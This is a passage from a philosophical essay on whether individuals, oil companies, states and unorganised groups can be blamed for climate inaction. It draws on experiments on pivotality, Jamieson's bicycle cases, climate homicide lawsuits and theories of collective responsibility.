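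Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) quoted both men in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* and tested this reasoning with mice. They asked 124 people, mostly students in Bonn, to choose whether to receive €10 and let a healthy mouse be gassed, or receive nothing and let it live. Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. If anyone in a group took the money, all eight of its mice died. Each person who took it got €10, whatever the others did. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, but participants learned this only afterwards.

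The money was chosen by 46.0 per cent of people who decided alone and 58.6 per cent of those in groups, where every mouse died. Only 17.9 per cent of those who were certain that their refusal would save no mice still refused.

Every mouse died mainly because one person taking the money was enough to kill all eight in a group. Even if people in groups had behaved exactly like those who decided alone, the chance that all eight would refuse would have been under 1 per cent (0.54 to the eighth power). The share who took the money was about 13 percentage points higher in groups, a smaller rise than one might expect. Given how people in groups actually chose, the chance that a person's seven companions would all refuse was about 1 in 480. Taking the money therefore killed, on average, about one-sixtieth of a mouse, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. But participants greatly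 overestimated their chance of being decisive, so many who refused may have thought they had a real chance of saving the mice.

Falk and colleagues found a larger effect when they replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept €10, compared with 58.3 per cent in groups of eight where one selfish choice cancelled everyone's donation. When the groups learned the result and chose again, the share keeping the money rose to 70.8 per cent, while it barely changed among people deciding alone.

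Other experiments have had mixed results. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, found that traders were more willing to ignore harm to others when they had little effect on how much the market traded. Danzer and Holzmann report that Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found only a limited effect, because social norms worked against the excuse. In three experiments with nearly 2,000 people, those who decided by majority vote whether to take money from charity were no more selfish than those who decided alone. This may be because a selfish vote gains nothing unless the majority is selfish too, whereas Falk's participants could be sure of their €10.

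These results measure how people behave, not how much blame they deserve. People do seem to apply a similar standard when they judge others. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, found that how easily someone could have been replaced affects how responsible we hold them. But people can use this excuse without believing it. Danzer and Holzmann asked 2,369 Germans to choose between a cheap flight and a more expensive train, with real money or a real donation to climate projects at stake for some of them. They told one group that someone else might take the seat on the flight if they didn't, and another group that the seat might stay empty. In the preliminary results, both statements made people more willing to fly.

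## How far climate inaction resembles murder

Andrew Fastow used murder as a counterexample to the idea that being replaceable excuses wrongdoing. He did not mean that hiding Enron's losses was as bad as killing someone. Other people compare climate inaction with murder to make a much bolder claim, that letting the planet warm is as bad as killing.

Murder has social causes and we still blame murderers, which is enough to challenge the claim that social causes always excuse people. Murder is rarer, bloodier and more deliberate than driving, but a counterexample needs only one shared feature, which here is having social causes. Similarly, slavery was once legal, which refutes the claim that whatever is legal is morally acceptable. Mentioning this to a neighbour who legally plays the drums at midnight doesn't suggest that he is as bad as a slave owner.

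Murderers intend to kill and motorists don't. That may be a good reason to blame motorists less, but it has nothing to do with social causes. The counterexample defeats one argument that motorists aren't at fault, but it doesn't show that they are.

The bolder claim that climate inaction is as bad as murder needs much more support. Its defenders have to show that inaction shares most of what makes murder so bad, or that the size of the harm makes up for whatever is missing.

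### Jill's bicycle

The philosopher Dale Jamieson used a series of cases to show how far climate change is from an ordinary wrong. In *The Moral and Political Challenges of Climate Change* (Jamieson and Glantz, 2006), he starts with what he calls a paradigm moral problem. One person intentionally harms another, we can identify both people and the harm, and everything happens close together in time and space. He then changes the case:

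1. Jack intentionally steals Jill's bicycle.
2. Jack is one of several strangers who each independently take one part of it, until nothing is left.
3. Jack takes one part from each of many bicycles, including Jill's.
4. Jack orders a used bicycle from a shop, and this starts a chain of events that ends with Jill, on another continent, losing hers.
5. Jack lives centuries before Jill and uses up materials that bicycle makers need, so she can never have one.
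6. Jack and many people he has never met, all acting independently, start a chain of events that stops many future people in another part of the world from ever having bicycles.

Jamieson thinks Jack's conduct is less clearly a moral problem in cases 2 to 5 than in case 1, and that in case 6 it may no longer seem like one at all. Some people have still harmed others, but we can hardly say who harmed whom, or how, so it is difficult to blame anyone. He thinks climate change has largely the same structure as case 6, but the harm is much worse. According to a teaching outline of a later paper, *Dale Jamieson, Climate Change (=CC), Responsibility, and Justice*, he concludes that we must revise our everyday idea of moral responsibility if we want it to cover climate change.

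The individual changes matter less than this suggests. In case 2, Jack still takes a pedal that he knows isn't his, so he is a thief, though he may not have stolen a whole bicycle. In case 3, he may steal as much as in case 1, though Jill loses less. Jack first seems innocent in case 4, probably because he has no idea that his order will lead to someone losing a bicycle. If he knew that the shop stole to order, we would blame him wherever Jill lived. Similarly, Jack in case 5 could hardly know what people would need centuries later, but the delay alone would not excuse him, just as it would not excuse a man who buried a bomb with a timer set for two hundred years.

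So Jack's apparent innocence depends largely on what he knows, which case 6 does not specify. Motorists today know much more than Jack does in case 5. Eizaguirre (2023), in *A Social Connection Model of Individual Responsibility to Face Climate Injustice*, cites Kyllönen's argument that people can now be morally blamed because they know they are contributing to a foreseeable harm. The low stakes also affect our judgement. If the strangers in case 2 each put a drop of poison in Jill's tea, knowing that the others were doing the same, almost everyone would agree that they were doing wrong.

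Stephen Gardiner objects that our moral concepts are good enough. According to Eizaguirre, Gardiner thinks the trouble is that people lack motivation and aren't used to thinking about how demanding their responsibilities can be. Jamieson himself supplies some evidence for this in *Responsibility and Climate Change* (2015), where he quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's remark that if gay sex or eating kittens caused climate change, millions of people would be protesting in the streets. If outrage depends on disgust more than on harm, the lack of outrage about emissions is weak evidence about whether they are wrong.

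People can also learn to see a remote harm as their own doing. Jamieson quotes a 1791 pamphlet by William Fox, which told the British that they consumed two ounces of human flesh with every pound of slave-grown sugar. Fox's readers were an ocean away from the plantations, and none of them alone kept slavery going, but he could reproach them without a new idea of responsibility.

Jamieson's second argument is about causes. To harm someone, an emission must affect the global climate, which must then produce a particular storm or heatwave. He compares this to many people each tossing "an invisible smidgen" into a blender, and asks whether any one of them is responsible for how the drink makes someone feel. He adds that we will never know what became of the particular molecules, but this is unimportant. An emission adds to the total even if nobody can trace its molecules, just as paying ten pounds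 into a bank raises the balance even if nobody can say where the note went.

The rest of Jamieson's argument is stronger. We will probably never know whether a particular drive helped cause a particular death, which is a good reason not to call the driver a killer. But the driver may still deserve some blame for the risk. Jamieson himself finds it strange to suppose that "together we can kill many people" without any of us being morally responsible.

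### Murder and emitting compared

Climate inaction differs from murder much more for some people than for others. The table compares a typical murderer with the Sunday driver and with the oil executive who read the forecasts of warming and paid to spread doubt about them.

| | Murderer | Sunday driver | Oil executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | To kill | To enjoy the drive | To protect profits, knowing the danger |
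| Victim | Usually a particular person | Nobody can say who | Many people, mostly unknown |
| Is one act enough? | Usually | No | No, but it may delay action by many others |
| Departure from normal conduct | Extreme | None | Large, though less so within the industry |
| Alternative | Not killing | Staying at home | Telling the truth or saying nothing |

Climate inaction differs from murder most in intention. We blame a driver who kills a child while texting, but not as much as one who aims his car at her. Most emitters are at worst like the driver who texts, and most take a far smaller risk.

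Whether anyone can identify the victim matters less. A man who poisons a jar on a supermarket shelf doesn't know who will buy it, but he is no better than a man who poisons someone he knows. A stranger difference, which Jamieson takes from Parfit, is that climate change will affect who meets whom and which children they have. Someone born in 2150 may therefore be unable to say that our emissions made her worse off, because she would probably never have existed if we had cut them. A murder victim, by contrast, would have been better off without the murder. This problem is hard, but it doesn't apply to people who are already alive, including nearly everyone whom heatwaves will kill in the next ten years.

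The firing squad example shows that people can be to blame for a death even if no one person's act was needed for it. The Sunday driver deserves much less blame than those soldiers because he can expect to do so little harm.

Driving is also normal, which doesn't make it right but does affect what we can infer about the driver. If a man drives to the beach, we can infer only that he likes the beach. But if he murders his neighbour, he has done something that nearly everyone around him has learned never to do, even in a country with a murder rate as high as South Africa's.

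Nobody needs to commit murder in daily life, but many people have to emit some carbon to get to work. We can therefore forbid murder completely, whereas a rule about emissions has to set a limit, and people can reasonably disagree about what it should be. Jamieson says that while the world economy runs on carbon, "no one has clean hands". This is true, but a warehouse worker is much less responsible than an executive.

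### A society that tolerates murder

It is better to compare a society that fails to cut its emissions with one that leaves a high murder rate unchecked than to compare an emitter with a killer. Hardly anyone in either society wants the victims to die. Officials can predict roughly how many people will die but not who they will be, and they know of measures that would save many of them. Those measures cost money and lose politicians votes. An ordinary voter can do little about either problem, while a minister can do much more.

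This parallel is closer because people do the same kind of wrong in both cases. A minister who blocks a good climate law, like the one who neglects to prevent murders, is to blame for letting people die rather than for killing them. Many ordinary people in both countries may also deserve some blame for tolerating deaths that they could help prevent without unreasonable sacrifice.

Climate inaction is not a perfect match for murder, because people in a rich country do emit the carbon, while most people in a violent country don't commit the murders. A closer comparison is a town whose residents celebrate weddings by firing rifles into the air. Every year a few bullets land in the village across the river and kill someone. Nobody knows whose bullets they were, and the town council refuses to ban the custom because it is popular. Each guest who fires is reckless, but hardly a murderer. The councillors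 may deserve more blame than any one guest, even if they never fire a shot.

The dead villagers had no vote in the town. Jamieson makes a similar point about the United States, where many of the people climate change will harm most can't take part in politics because they live abroad or have not been born. In a democracy with a high murder rate, victims' families can at least vote against the government. This difference helps explain why governments neglect the climate, but it doesn't make the neglect any better.

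Climate inaction is easier to excuse in one respect. A country can reduce its own murder rate without help, but it cannot stop global warming alone, although it can still do its share.

Some people apply the comparison with killing to whole nations. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, called climate change an act of aggression by the rich against the poor. According to the teaching outline, Jamieson replies that climate change is not like one country invading another. An invading army intends to attack, while Canadians who heat their homes do not intend to flood Bangladesh, so the charge of neglect fits much better than aggression.

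### Prosecuting oil companies for homicide

Oil companies that misled the public about climate change are closer to murderers than motorists are. Arnet says that billions of people contribute to climate change, but only a few could have made an appreciable difference by acting differently. "Almost all of us have left a light on," he writes, but few of us knew about climate change in the 1970s and chose to hide it.

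In *Climate Homicide*, Arkush and Braman (2024) argue that American prosecutors could charge fossil fuel companies over climate deaths. They cite a study that attributes 1,110 heat deaths a year in a group of American cities to climate change. They consider only charges that don't require an intent to kill, which they don't claim the companies had. Negligent homicide covers people who should have known about a risk of death, and involuntary manslaughter covers those who knew and went ahead. Some states also convict people of manslaughter if they cause a death by committing a minor crime, or of murder if the crime is serious. Arkush and Braman think fraud might count as such a crime.

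The fifth charge is "depraved heart" murder, which means killing someone through extreme indifference to human life. In American law, a person can commit it without wanting anyone to die. In 1946 a Pennsylvania court upheld a murder conviction against a young man who shot his friend in a game of "Russian Poker". He had thought the bullet was in the last chamber, and he was horrified when the gun went off.

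Prosecutors would also have to prove that a company caused a death. Arkush and Braman say that most courts require only that the defendant contributed to or hastened the death. In one California case, several people fired guns and nobody could establish whose bullet killed a bystander, but the court saw no bar to finding that the defendant had contributed by joining in the shooting.

This may be too optimistic. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to hold a heroin dealer liable for a customer's death because the customer had taken several drugs and might have died without the heroin. The ruling concerned a federal drug law, so state courts need not follow it in homicide cases, but a company's lawyers would certainly cite it. If any contribution were enough for liability, the airlines and perhaps the consultant would be liable too. Prosecutors would have to rely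 on how much the companies contributed and on what they knew and hid.

The companies could say that their customers burned the fuel. Arkush and Braman reply that other people's actions clear a defendant only if he could not have foreseen them, and oil companies knew their customers would burn it. The companies could also point out that governments licensed and subsidised them and leased them land for drilling. The reply is that governments license drivers too, and still prosecute those who kill people recklessly. The power company PG&E was heavily regulated, but it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its power lines started a wildfire in California in 2018.

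A better objection to prosecuting oil companies for homicide is that fossil fuels also saved lives by heating homes and running hospitals. Arkush and Braman answer that most states don't allow a defence of necessity in homicide cases. But to convict someone of recklessness, a jury must find that the risk was unjustifiable, and the fuel's benefits are relevant to that. They help to justify selling the fuel but not lying about it. Prosecutors who rely on the lies must then show that people died because of them, which is difficult because governments did far too little even after the UN's scientists warned them in 1990.

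Arkush and Braman also list people convicted for much less. One was a father who crossed a road to talk to a friend. His five-year-old son followed him and was killed by a car. It seems unfair to prosecute him and ignore an oil company, but one could also conclude that nobody should have prosecuted the father.

Some supporters of prosecuting oil companies for climate deaths want prosecutions mainly for the bargaining power. They would use the threat of conviction to turn the companies into public benefit corporations, rather than jail executives or abruptly stop fuel production. They take this remedy from the case against the opioid maker Purdue Pharma. Arnet describes another proposal, by the political theorist Catriona McKinnon, to create a crime of "postericide", which would cover reckless conduct "fit to bring about the extinction of humanity". Prosecutors would not have to link a company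 to a particular death, but they would have to show a danger of extinction, which would be hard to prove in a case about oil.

No prosecutor had brought a climate homicide charge when Arkush and Braman wrote, though Arkush thought some were "at least listening and curious", according to TRAILS's *'Climate homicide'*. The closest case so far is a civil suit that Misti Leon filed in 2025 against seven oil and gas companies, alleging that they had failed to warn the public. Her mother, Juliana, died of overheating in Washington state in June 2021, on the hottest day in the state's history. Scientists said the heatwave would have been "virtually impossible" without climate change, and it killed an estimated 1,200 people in the region, according to Yoder (2026) in *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'*.

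In July 2026 Judge Matthew Lapin refused to dismiss the case, writing, "This case is about a single individual" (Clark 2026, *Judge advances first wrongful death lawsuit against oil industry*). Leon's claim has some features that Jamieson thought climate change lacked, since it identifies a victim, a day and seven defendants. But the judge decided only that it could go ahead. Leon still has to show that her mother would probably have lived if the companies had been honest, and a prosecutor would have to prove a criminal case beyond reasonable doubt. The two sides have since argued about how far her legal theory extends, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Say Estate Can't Expand Heat Wave Death Theory*.

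The Supreme Court may soon make such claims harder to bring. On 5 October 2026 it heard a case in which Boulder, Colorado, wants oil companies to pay for climate damage. Kusnetz's *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (2026) reports that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead. The Trump administration urged the court to end the case, and KSUT's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) reported that no ruling was expected for several months. The main dispute is whether federal law blocks such state-law claims, so the companies could win without any court deciding whether they deceived anyone.

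## Whether states, companies and whole societies can be blamed

Misti Leon is suing seven companies, not the people who ran them, over her mother's death. The law allows this, but some philosophers deny that a company can deserve moral blame. Their view seems to support the last version of the systemic defence, which says that no one is to blame for global warming because no agent controlled it.

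The defence that states and companies lack control fails if it assumes that blame requires control over the whole outcome. A man who starts a fire in a dry forest loses control of it within minutes, but he is still to blame for the houses that burn down, because he controlled whether he lit it and could foresee the rest. A more plausible requirement is that agents control their own conduct, and states seem to meet it. China cannot set the world's temperature, but it can decide how many coal plants to approve. Anyone who wants to keep the defence would have to show that states and companies do not control even their own conduct, or that they are not agents.

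### The case for blaming only individuals

In 1948, when many people held the whole German nation guilty of Nazi crimes, the philosopher H. D. Lewis wrote that only individuals bear moral responsibility and that collective responsibility is "barbarous". He was outraged at the idea of blaming people for what others did. His objection is a good reason not to blame a refinery cleaner for her employer's advertisements, but it counts against blaming the employer only if blame for a company always falls on everyone who works there.

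R. S. Downie argued in 1969 that blame requires a morally faulty decision, and that only individuals make moral choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jan Narveson wrote in 2002 that only an individual can "literally" bear full responsibility. On this view, we can call a company guilty only as a metaphor.

Peter French replied that some things are true only of groups, since no single person can disband or pass an amendment. This is correct but does little to show that groups can be blamed. A heap of sand can be cone-shaped although no grain is, and a heap can't do wrong. Deborah Tollefsen points out that we resent companies as well as people, and argues that this resentment is not just misdirected anger at their staff. But people also get angry with printers, so resentment of companies doesn't by itself show that they can be blamed.

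Matthew Baddorf's objection is harder to answer. He argues that only conscious things have minds, and that groups are not conscious, so they are not fit targets for blame. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess think that a company can nevertheless have the capacities that go with guilt and indignation. It can admit a wrong and change its ways, for example, though it feels no distress. Neta Crawford, who writes about armies whose rules of engagement lead soldiers to kill civilians, makes a weaker claim. She denies that an army has a soul to taint, but thinks it can be a morally bad organisation that ought to apologise, make amends and change. This is a weaker kind of blame than we direct at a murderer, but it is more than we could direct at a printer, which cannot apologise.

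### What a group needs to be fit for blame

Philosophers who defend blaming groups rarely think every group can be blamed. French distinguished an aggregate, which is "merely a collection of people", from a conglomerate, which has an identity beyond that of its current members. The passengers on a bus are an aggregate, while the bus company is a conglomerate. A conglomerate has procedures for making decisions, enforces standards of conduct on its members, and gives them roles with defined powers.

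In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) builds on his earlier work with Philip Pettit to set out conditions for being fit for blame that apply to people and groups alike. An agent must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and to act on those judgments. It must also have the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to it, and the freedom and control that its choices require. List treats these conditions as jointly sufficient, so a group that meets them is fit for blame whether or not it has feelings.

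Before a group can judge right and wrong, it must be an agent. For List, an agent needs only something that works like beliefs, something that works like goals, and the ability to act on both, so even a thermostat qualifies. He argues that firms and states really have beliefs and goals because social scientists cannot explain their behaviour without assuming so. A sceptic could answer that economists also assume shoppers are perfectly rational, and that this assumption is not evidence that they are.

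A better reason to take group judgments seriously is that they can differ from those of every member. In List's example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
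| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No |

If the court votes on the three questions and then draws the conclusion, it will find the defendant liable, although every judge thinks he isn't. A cabinet could license an oil field in the same way. Suppose its rules require a licence if a field is safe, profitable and compatible with the country's climate target, and each of three ministers doubts a different condition. Two of the three ministers accept each condition, so the cabinet grants a licence that all three think it should refuse.

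The cabinet's decision was hardly just what its members thought. But the ministers still bear some blame, because they could see where the procedure was leading and any of them could have asked for a vote on the licence itself.

List also discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List rejects as wishful thinking the argument that the company must have been to blame because there would otherwise be too little blame to go round. If a crowd stampedes through a freak coincidence and nobody acted badly, no one is to blame. The ferry company deserved blame only if it met the conditions for blame itself.

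### A state and an oil company

A functioning state meets List's conditions fairly easily. The Netherlands, for example, has a parliament that argues about what is right, courts that can tell ministers they have broken the law, and its own climate scientists. The state decides which power stations to permit and how heavily to tax petrol. Voters and European law limit its choices, but a person with a demanding family and a strict employer also makes choices within limits. A state in a civil war, whose ministries no longer obey the same government, might not qualify.

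A group can be fit for blame without deserving it. For example, a state that did its full share to cut emissions would meet all the conditions for being fit for blame but would not be at fault.

ExxonMobil had the information, since its own scientists supplied it. It also had a choice. Competition may have made it hard to stop selling oil, but it did not force the company to fund efforts to cast doubt on climate science. The ability to make moral judgments is a harder condition to meet. List sees no reason why a company could not have procedures for making them, but whether it does depends on how its founders and directors set it up. If a company's procedures cover only profit and legal risk, it may not meet this condition. It would then have a better excuse than a rival whose ethics committee considered the moral questions and got them wrong.

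List proposes refusing powerful organisations a charter or operating licence unless they can show that they are fit to be held responsible. Under that rule, a ferry company that wasn't fit to be held responsible should never have been allowed to run ferries. The rule would help in future, but it leaves the existing amoral company with its excuse. One could answer that the company needs only the capacity for moral judgment, not a committee devoted to it. If its directors can put a lawsuit on the agenda, they can also put a moral complaint there. If a company really could not consider such a complaint, the people who designed it that way would have to justify that design.

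### The objection about control

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit said they need not explain what control is, because the question is no harder for groups than for individuals. Marion Smiley, in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, agrees that it is no harder, but objects that we still have to know what control by a group would be, beyond control by its members, and whether it is possible.

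List and Pettit answer this in part by arguing that control can exist at two levels at once. Suppose a company has a firm policy of taking the cheapest bid for safety equipment, which makes it nearly certain that somebody will buy cheap valves. The purchasing manager on duty one day signs the order, but if she had been ill, her deputy would have signed it. The policy explains why the company bought cheap valves, and her signature explains how it happened that day.

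Hess and Kenneth Silver look instead at how a group responds to reasons. For Silver, a group has enough control if it is sensitive to reasons and can act because of them, whether or not it has a mind. We can check for this by looking at what makes a company change its behaviour. If it drops a dangerous product after its own doctors report that the product kills people, it seems to respond to reasons. If it drops the product only when a court fines it, it responds to fines, which shows less control but still much more than none.

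Smiley's objection may still hold, because neither answer fully explains how a group's control differs from the combined control of its members. But the objection gives little support to the systemic defence. If the company had no control beyond that of its directors, then the directors had the control, and we should blame them.

### Strangers who fail to organise

Mankind, the affluent, motorists and "our generation" have no governing body to make decisions for them. If only organised groups can deserve blame, then none of these can be blamed as a group.

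Virginia Held argued against this restriction in a 1970 paper about strangers who witness an attack. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) gives a version in which a bully beats a defenceless passenger on an underground train. Any two of the other passengers could stop the bully together, though none could alone, and no one does anything. Held thought we could blame the passengers as a group for failing to act, even though they had no way of making decisions together, because they could have created one.

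In another of Held's cases, three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding from the leg. They cannot agree on what to do first, so they do nothing. Held thought they might not be to blame for failing to take the right action, since it wasn't obvious to them, but that they were to blame for failing to find a way to decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* calls this puzzling. The man needed someone with good sense to take charge and put on a tourniquet, and each of the three is to blame for not doing so. Once we have blamed all three, it is hard to see what blame is left for the group.

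According to Held, if a random collection of people is to blame, then every member is, though perhaps to different degrees. Schmid asks what each passenger on the train would be to blame for. None of them could have overpowered the bully alone, and none had a duty to risk her life by trying. Each could have tried to gather the others, but failing to do that is an individual fault, distinct from the group's failure to stop the beating.

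He also imagines a passenger who calls the police and begs the others to help, while they all avoid her eye. The passengers still failed to act as a group, and she was one of them, but she did nothing wrong. So if the group is to blame, not every member is. Schmid himself thinks the failure belongs to all of them if they were jointly aware of what was happening, but the blame then passes to those who refused to help. This seems right about who deserves blame, though it also makes blaming the group seem like a step towards blaming particular people.

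Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, distinguishes individual blame from blame shared as a group. An injured man lies under a girder that two people could lift together, and only you and I know about him. If we have no way of communicating, neither of us is to blame for his death. If I refuse even to consider what we could do together, I am individually to blame. If we both want to lift the girder but he dies while we argue over whether to heave on "three" or on "ten", Petersson thinks we might be to blame as a pair, because we were both considering what we could do as a group and got it wrong.

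Sara Rachel Chant offers a case in which a group seems blameworthy even though no member is. Three people hold each other at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst. Together they have enough water to save her, but whoever lowers a gun first may get everyone shot. Governments sometimes claim to be in a similar position, saying they would cut emissions faster if they weren't afraid of losing industry to countries that don't. But governments can negotiate without that kind of danger, and a country that cuts emissions first usually risks no more than losing some trade.

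### Humanity and the affluent

Held's argument works best for a few people who can see the victim and talk to each other. Humanity is about eight billion people, including babies and a great many people who have emitted almost nothing. Petersson considers whether a whole population could be to blame for failing to overthrow a dictator. He mentions illiterate shepherds who have no idea what people could achieve by organising, and it would be absurd to blame them. He concludes that entire populations will rarely if ever be to blame, though particular people who could have started a revolt may well be. The population of the whole world is even less likely to be to blame than that of one country.

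The affluent are a better candidate for blame. Most of them can read about climate change, talk to each other and vote. They also have governments, so they wouldn't have to create an organisation from nothing. They are less like strangers on a train than like residents of a city who keep voting against paying for a police force. But if that is their fault, we can blame the city and the people who voted that way, without blaming an unorganised group called "the affluent".

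Some people do resemble Petersson's pair at the girder. Since 1995, delegates from nearly every country have met almost every year to discuss what the world can do together about the climate, and they have often spent the last night arguing over wording. Some of those delegates were trying hard to reach an agreement and others were trying to prevent one, so it would be unfair to blame them equally.

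### Duties to form a group

Several philosophers have tried to say what people owe when they could prevent a harm together but aren't yet organised to do it. Joseph Metz (2021) asks how a woman's inaction could have contributed to the failure to stop global warming if she could not have stopped it herself. He answers that people could have prevented the warming as a group, so they collectively failed to prevent it.

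A group can be blamed for failing to prevent a harm only if it had a duty to act as well as the ability. A group of neighbours could together paint my house, but they do no wrong by leaving it alone. Violetta Igneski (2020) holds that a group has such a duty when there is evidence that it can prevent a harm and its members know this or should know it. Smiley replies that we must also ask whether this harm should take priority over others the same people could prevent, and whether it is fair to ask them to act. The people who could slow global warming could also do much more about malaria, and they may not be able to do everything.

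Elizabeth Cripps argues that people have a collective duty to set up a global institution to deal with climate change. Her thesis, *Individuals, society and the world*, bases this duty partly on people's shared interest in stopping climate change. It also argues that people can be collectively responsible, in a weak sense, for the predictable result of their separate acts, even if they never meant to act together. Her later book, *Climate Change and the Moral Agent*, adds that people can together help the victims of climate change, which gives even those who have emitted very little a reason to join in, if they have the means.

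Philosophers disagree about what this duty requires of one person. Cripps puts promoting collective action first. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, starts from the same account but argues that each emitter has a primary duty to cut her own emissions. If people are blamed for belonging to a group whose emissions do harm, leaving the group seems a natural response. But someone who gives up her car and takes no political action has done little to create a global institution.

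Stephanie Collins holds that only an organised group can have duties of its own, but that individuals can have duties to take steps towards organising one. This fits the train well, because we can tell each passenger to catch another's eye, which is more useful than telling "the passengers" to do something. Her view also gives the simplest explanation of why the woman who begged for help is blameless, since she did what she ought to have done, even though it didn't work.

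It is hard to know how much to ask of people. On the train, a minute's effort shows whether anyone will help, but a citizen who writes to her representative and joins a march can't know whether a third or a tenth attempt would succeed. Similar doubts arise within a single country. de Haan and Schwenkenbecher (2024), in *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group*, examine what they call the "Simple View", that citizens together have a duty to create just institutions and each has a duty to do her part. Her part is easy to define when somebody has drawn up a plan. Without one, the most we can say is that she should do a reasonable amount to get a plan made, and people who have never tried fall short of that.

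### Whether blame passes to members

Like Cooper, who made the point about clubs, French denied that the members of a company or state automatically deserve blame whenever it does. But he thought many of them would deserve blame of their own.

Whether individuals share the blame for what a group does depends on what each of them did. List suggests looking at those who carried out the group's decisions, such as managers and officials, those who authorised the decisions, such as directors and shareholders, and those who designed the organisation. They bear responsibility only if they played these roles knowingly and voluntarily. By this standard, the oil executive who paid for the campaign to cast doubt on climate science very likely bears responsibility, while someone whose pension fund owns a few oil shares without her knowledge does not.

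How easily people could leave a group also matters. Narveson thinks responsibility shrinks as membership becomes less voluntary. An oil company's marketing director applied for the job and can resign, whereas most citizens were born into their country and would find it hard to move to another.

Joel Feinberg argued in 1968 that members of a group may share a fault even though only one of them causes any harm. Suppose everyone at a party drives home drunk and only one of them hits somebody. Feinberg wrote that this driver is guilty of more than the others, but not necessarily "more guilty". They were all equally reckless and he was unlucky. Similarly, two voters may both reject a carbon tax to save a few pounds a month, one in a country where the tax fails by a single vote and the other in a country where it passes anyway. They have the same fault, although only one of them helped to defeat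 a tax.

Feinberg's approach lets us blame many people at once without blaming any of them for someone else's fault, but it requires us to show that they all share the fault. People who voted against the tax, for example, may have done so out of greed or because it would have left them unable to heat their homes.

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers went much further in *The Question of German Guilt*, a book based on lectures he gave just after the war. He thought that human solidarity makes each person partly responsible for all wrongs done anywhere, especially crimes they witness or know about. Anyone who does not do everything they can to stop those crimes is guilty too, and Jaspers called this "metaphysical guilt". If it exists, nearly every adult who reads the news is guilty of climate inaction and of many other wrongs.

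Critics object that metaphysical guilt breaks the connection between guilt and control, since nobody chooses to be born in a particular country, or to be human. Jaspers gives some ground for a milder reading, since he thought only God could judge metaphysical guilt and so was not inviting us to blame our neighbours for it. A decent person might well feel something like it after surviving a disaster that killed others, and that feeling can be admirable even if it is not a good basis for blaming anyone.

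Most writers on collective responsibility, including Feinberg and French, agree that people who openly resist a group's wrongs do not share the blame for them. Juha Räikkä disagrees. He argues that an opponent of pollution who depends on the polluting system still supports it, and may share the blame even if she acted as she should have. This is very hard to accept, because if she did everything she should have, we have nothing to blame her for, even if she regrets depending on the system.

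### Ludwig's return to individuals

Kirk Ludwig (2019) thinks there are no group agents to blame. In *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, he argues that when we say a group did something, we mean that each of its members contributed to it. So when we blame a group, we must be able to distribute all the blame to its members. Otherwise, he says, blaming the group would give nobody a moral reason to change.

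Ludwig thinks each member bears the full blame, however large the group. Suppose ten men beat another man to death, and each strikes an equal share of the blows. If the blame were divided among them, each would be to blame for a tenth of a death, and adding men to the gang would make each member less guilty. Ludwig concludes that each is as much to blame as if he had killed the man alone, because each intended the death and acted to bring it about.

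He then extends this conclusion to harm that nobody intends. In his example, an aquarium pays people a dollar for every bucket of water they pour into a tank. Ten men are pouring independently when each sees that a toddler has fallen in and will drown when the tank is full. They keep pouring and the child drowns. Ludwig holds each of them fully responsible for the death, though none of them wanted it.

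The men at the aquarium deserve severe blame, partly for pouring and partly because any of them could have put his bucket down and pulled the child out. The case would be more like climate change if millions of people each added a teaspoonful and none of them could reach the child. They might still be wrong to pour, but few people would call each of them as bad as someone who drowned a child alone.

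Ludwig makes an exception that may apply to emissions. An armoured car overturns and twenty bystanders take $1,000 each. Although each can see that the total loss will be $20,000, each is responsible only for $1,000, because the total is just the sum of the separate thefts. Climate change is a mixture of the two cases. Warming adds up tonne by tonne, like the stolen money, but a death in a flood can't be divided into small pieces. If we judge people by the expected harm of their own emissions, as Nolt's and Bressler's calculations allow, we can hold the Sunday driver responsible for some of the harm rather than all or none of it.

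Another reason to resist assigning the full amount of blame is that blame depends partly on what an act shows about the person. Ludwig says he is evaluating acts and not the people who do them, and he grants that intending harm may show a worse character than indifference to it. So his argument could establish that ten men each did something as wrong as killing a child without establishing that they all deserve as much blame as a killer.

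Ludwig admits that his result "may seem incredible" for climate change. He softens it by noting that people have many other obligations and that governments already exist to act for everyone. He derives only a minimal duty for citizens of a democracy, which is to try to influence climate policy, at least by voting for people who will act on it. He holds that citizens who don't try cannot escape responsibility for the consequences.

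Ludwig's view is worse for the systemic defence than List's. Showing that states and companies are not agents would rule out blaming them, but if Ludwig is even partly right, all the blame would then fall on people.

### Courts and the argument from a small share

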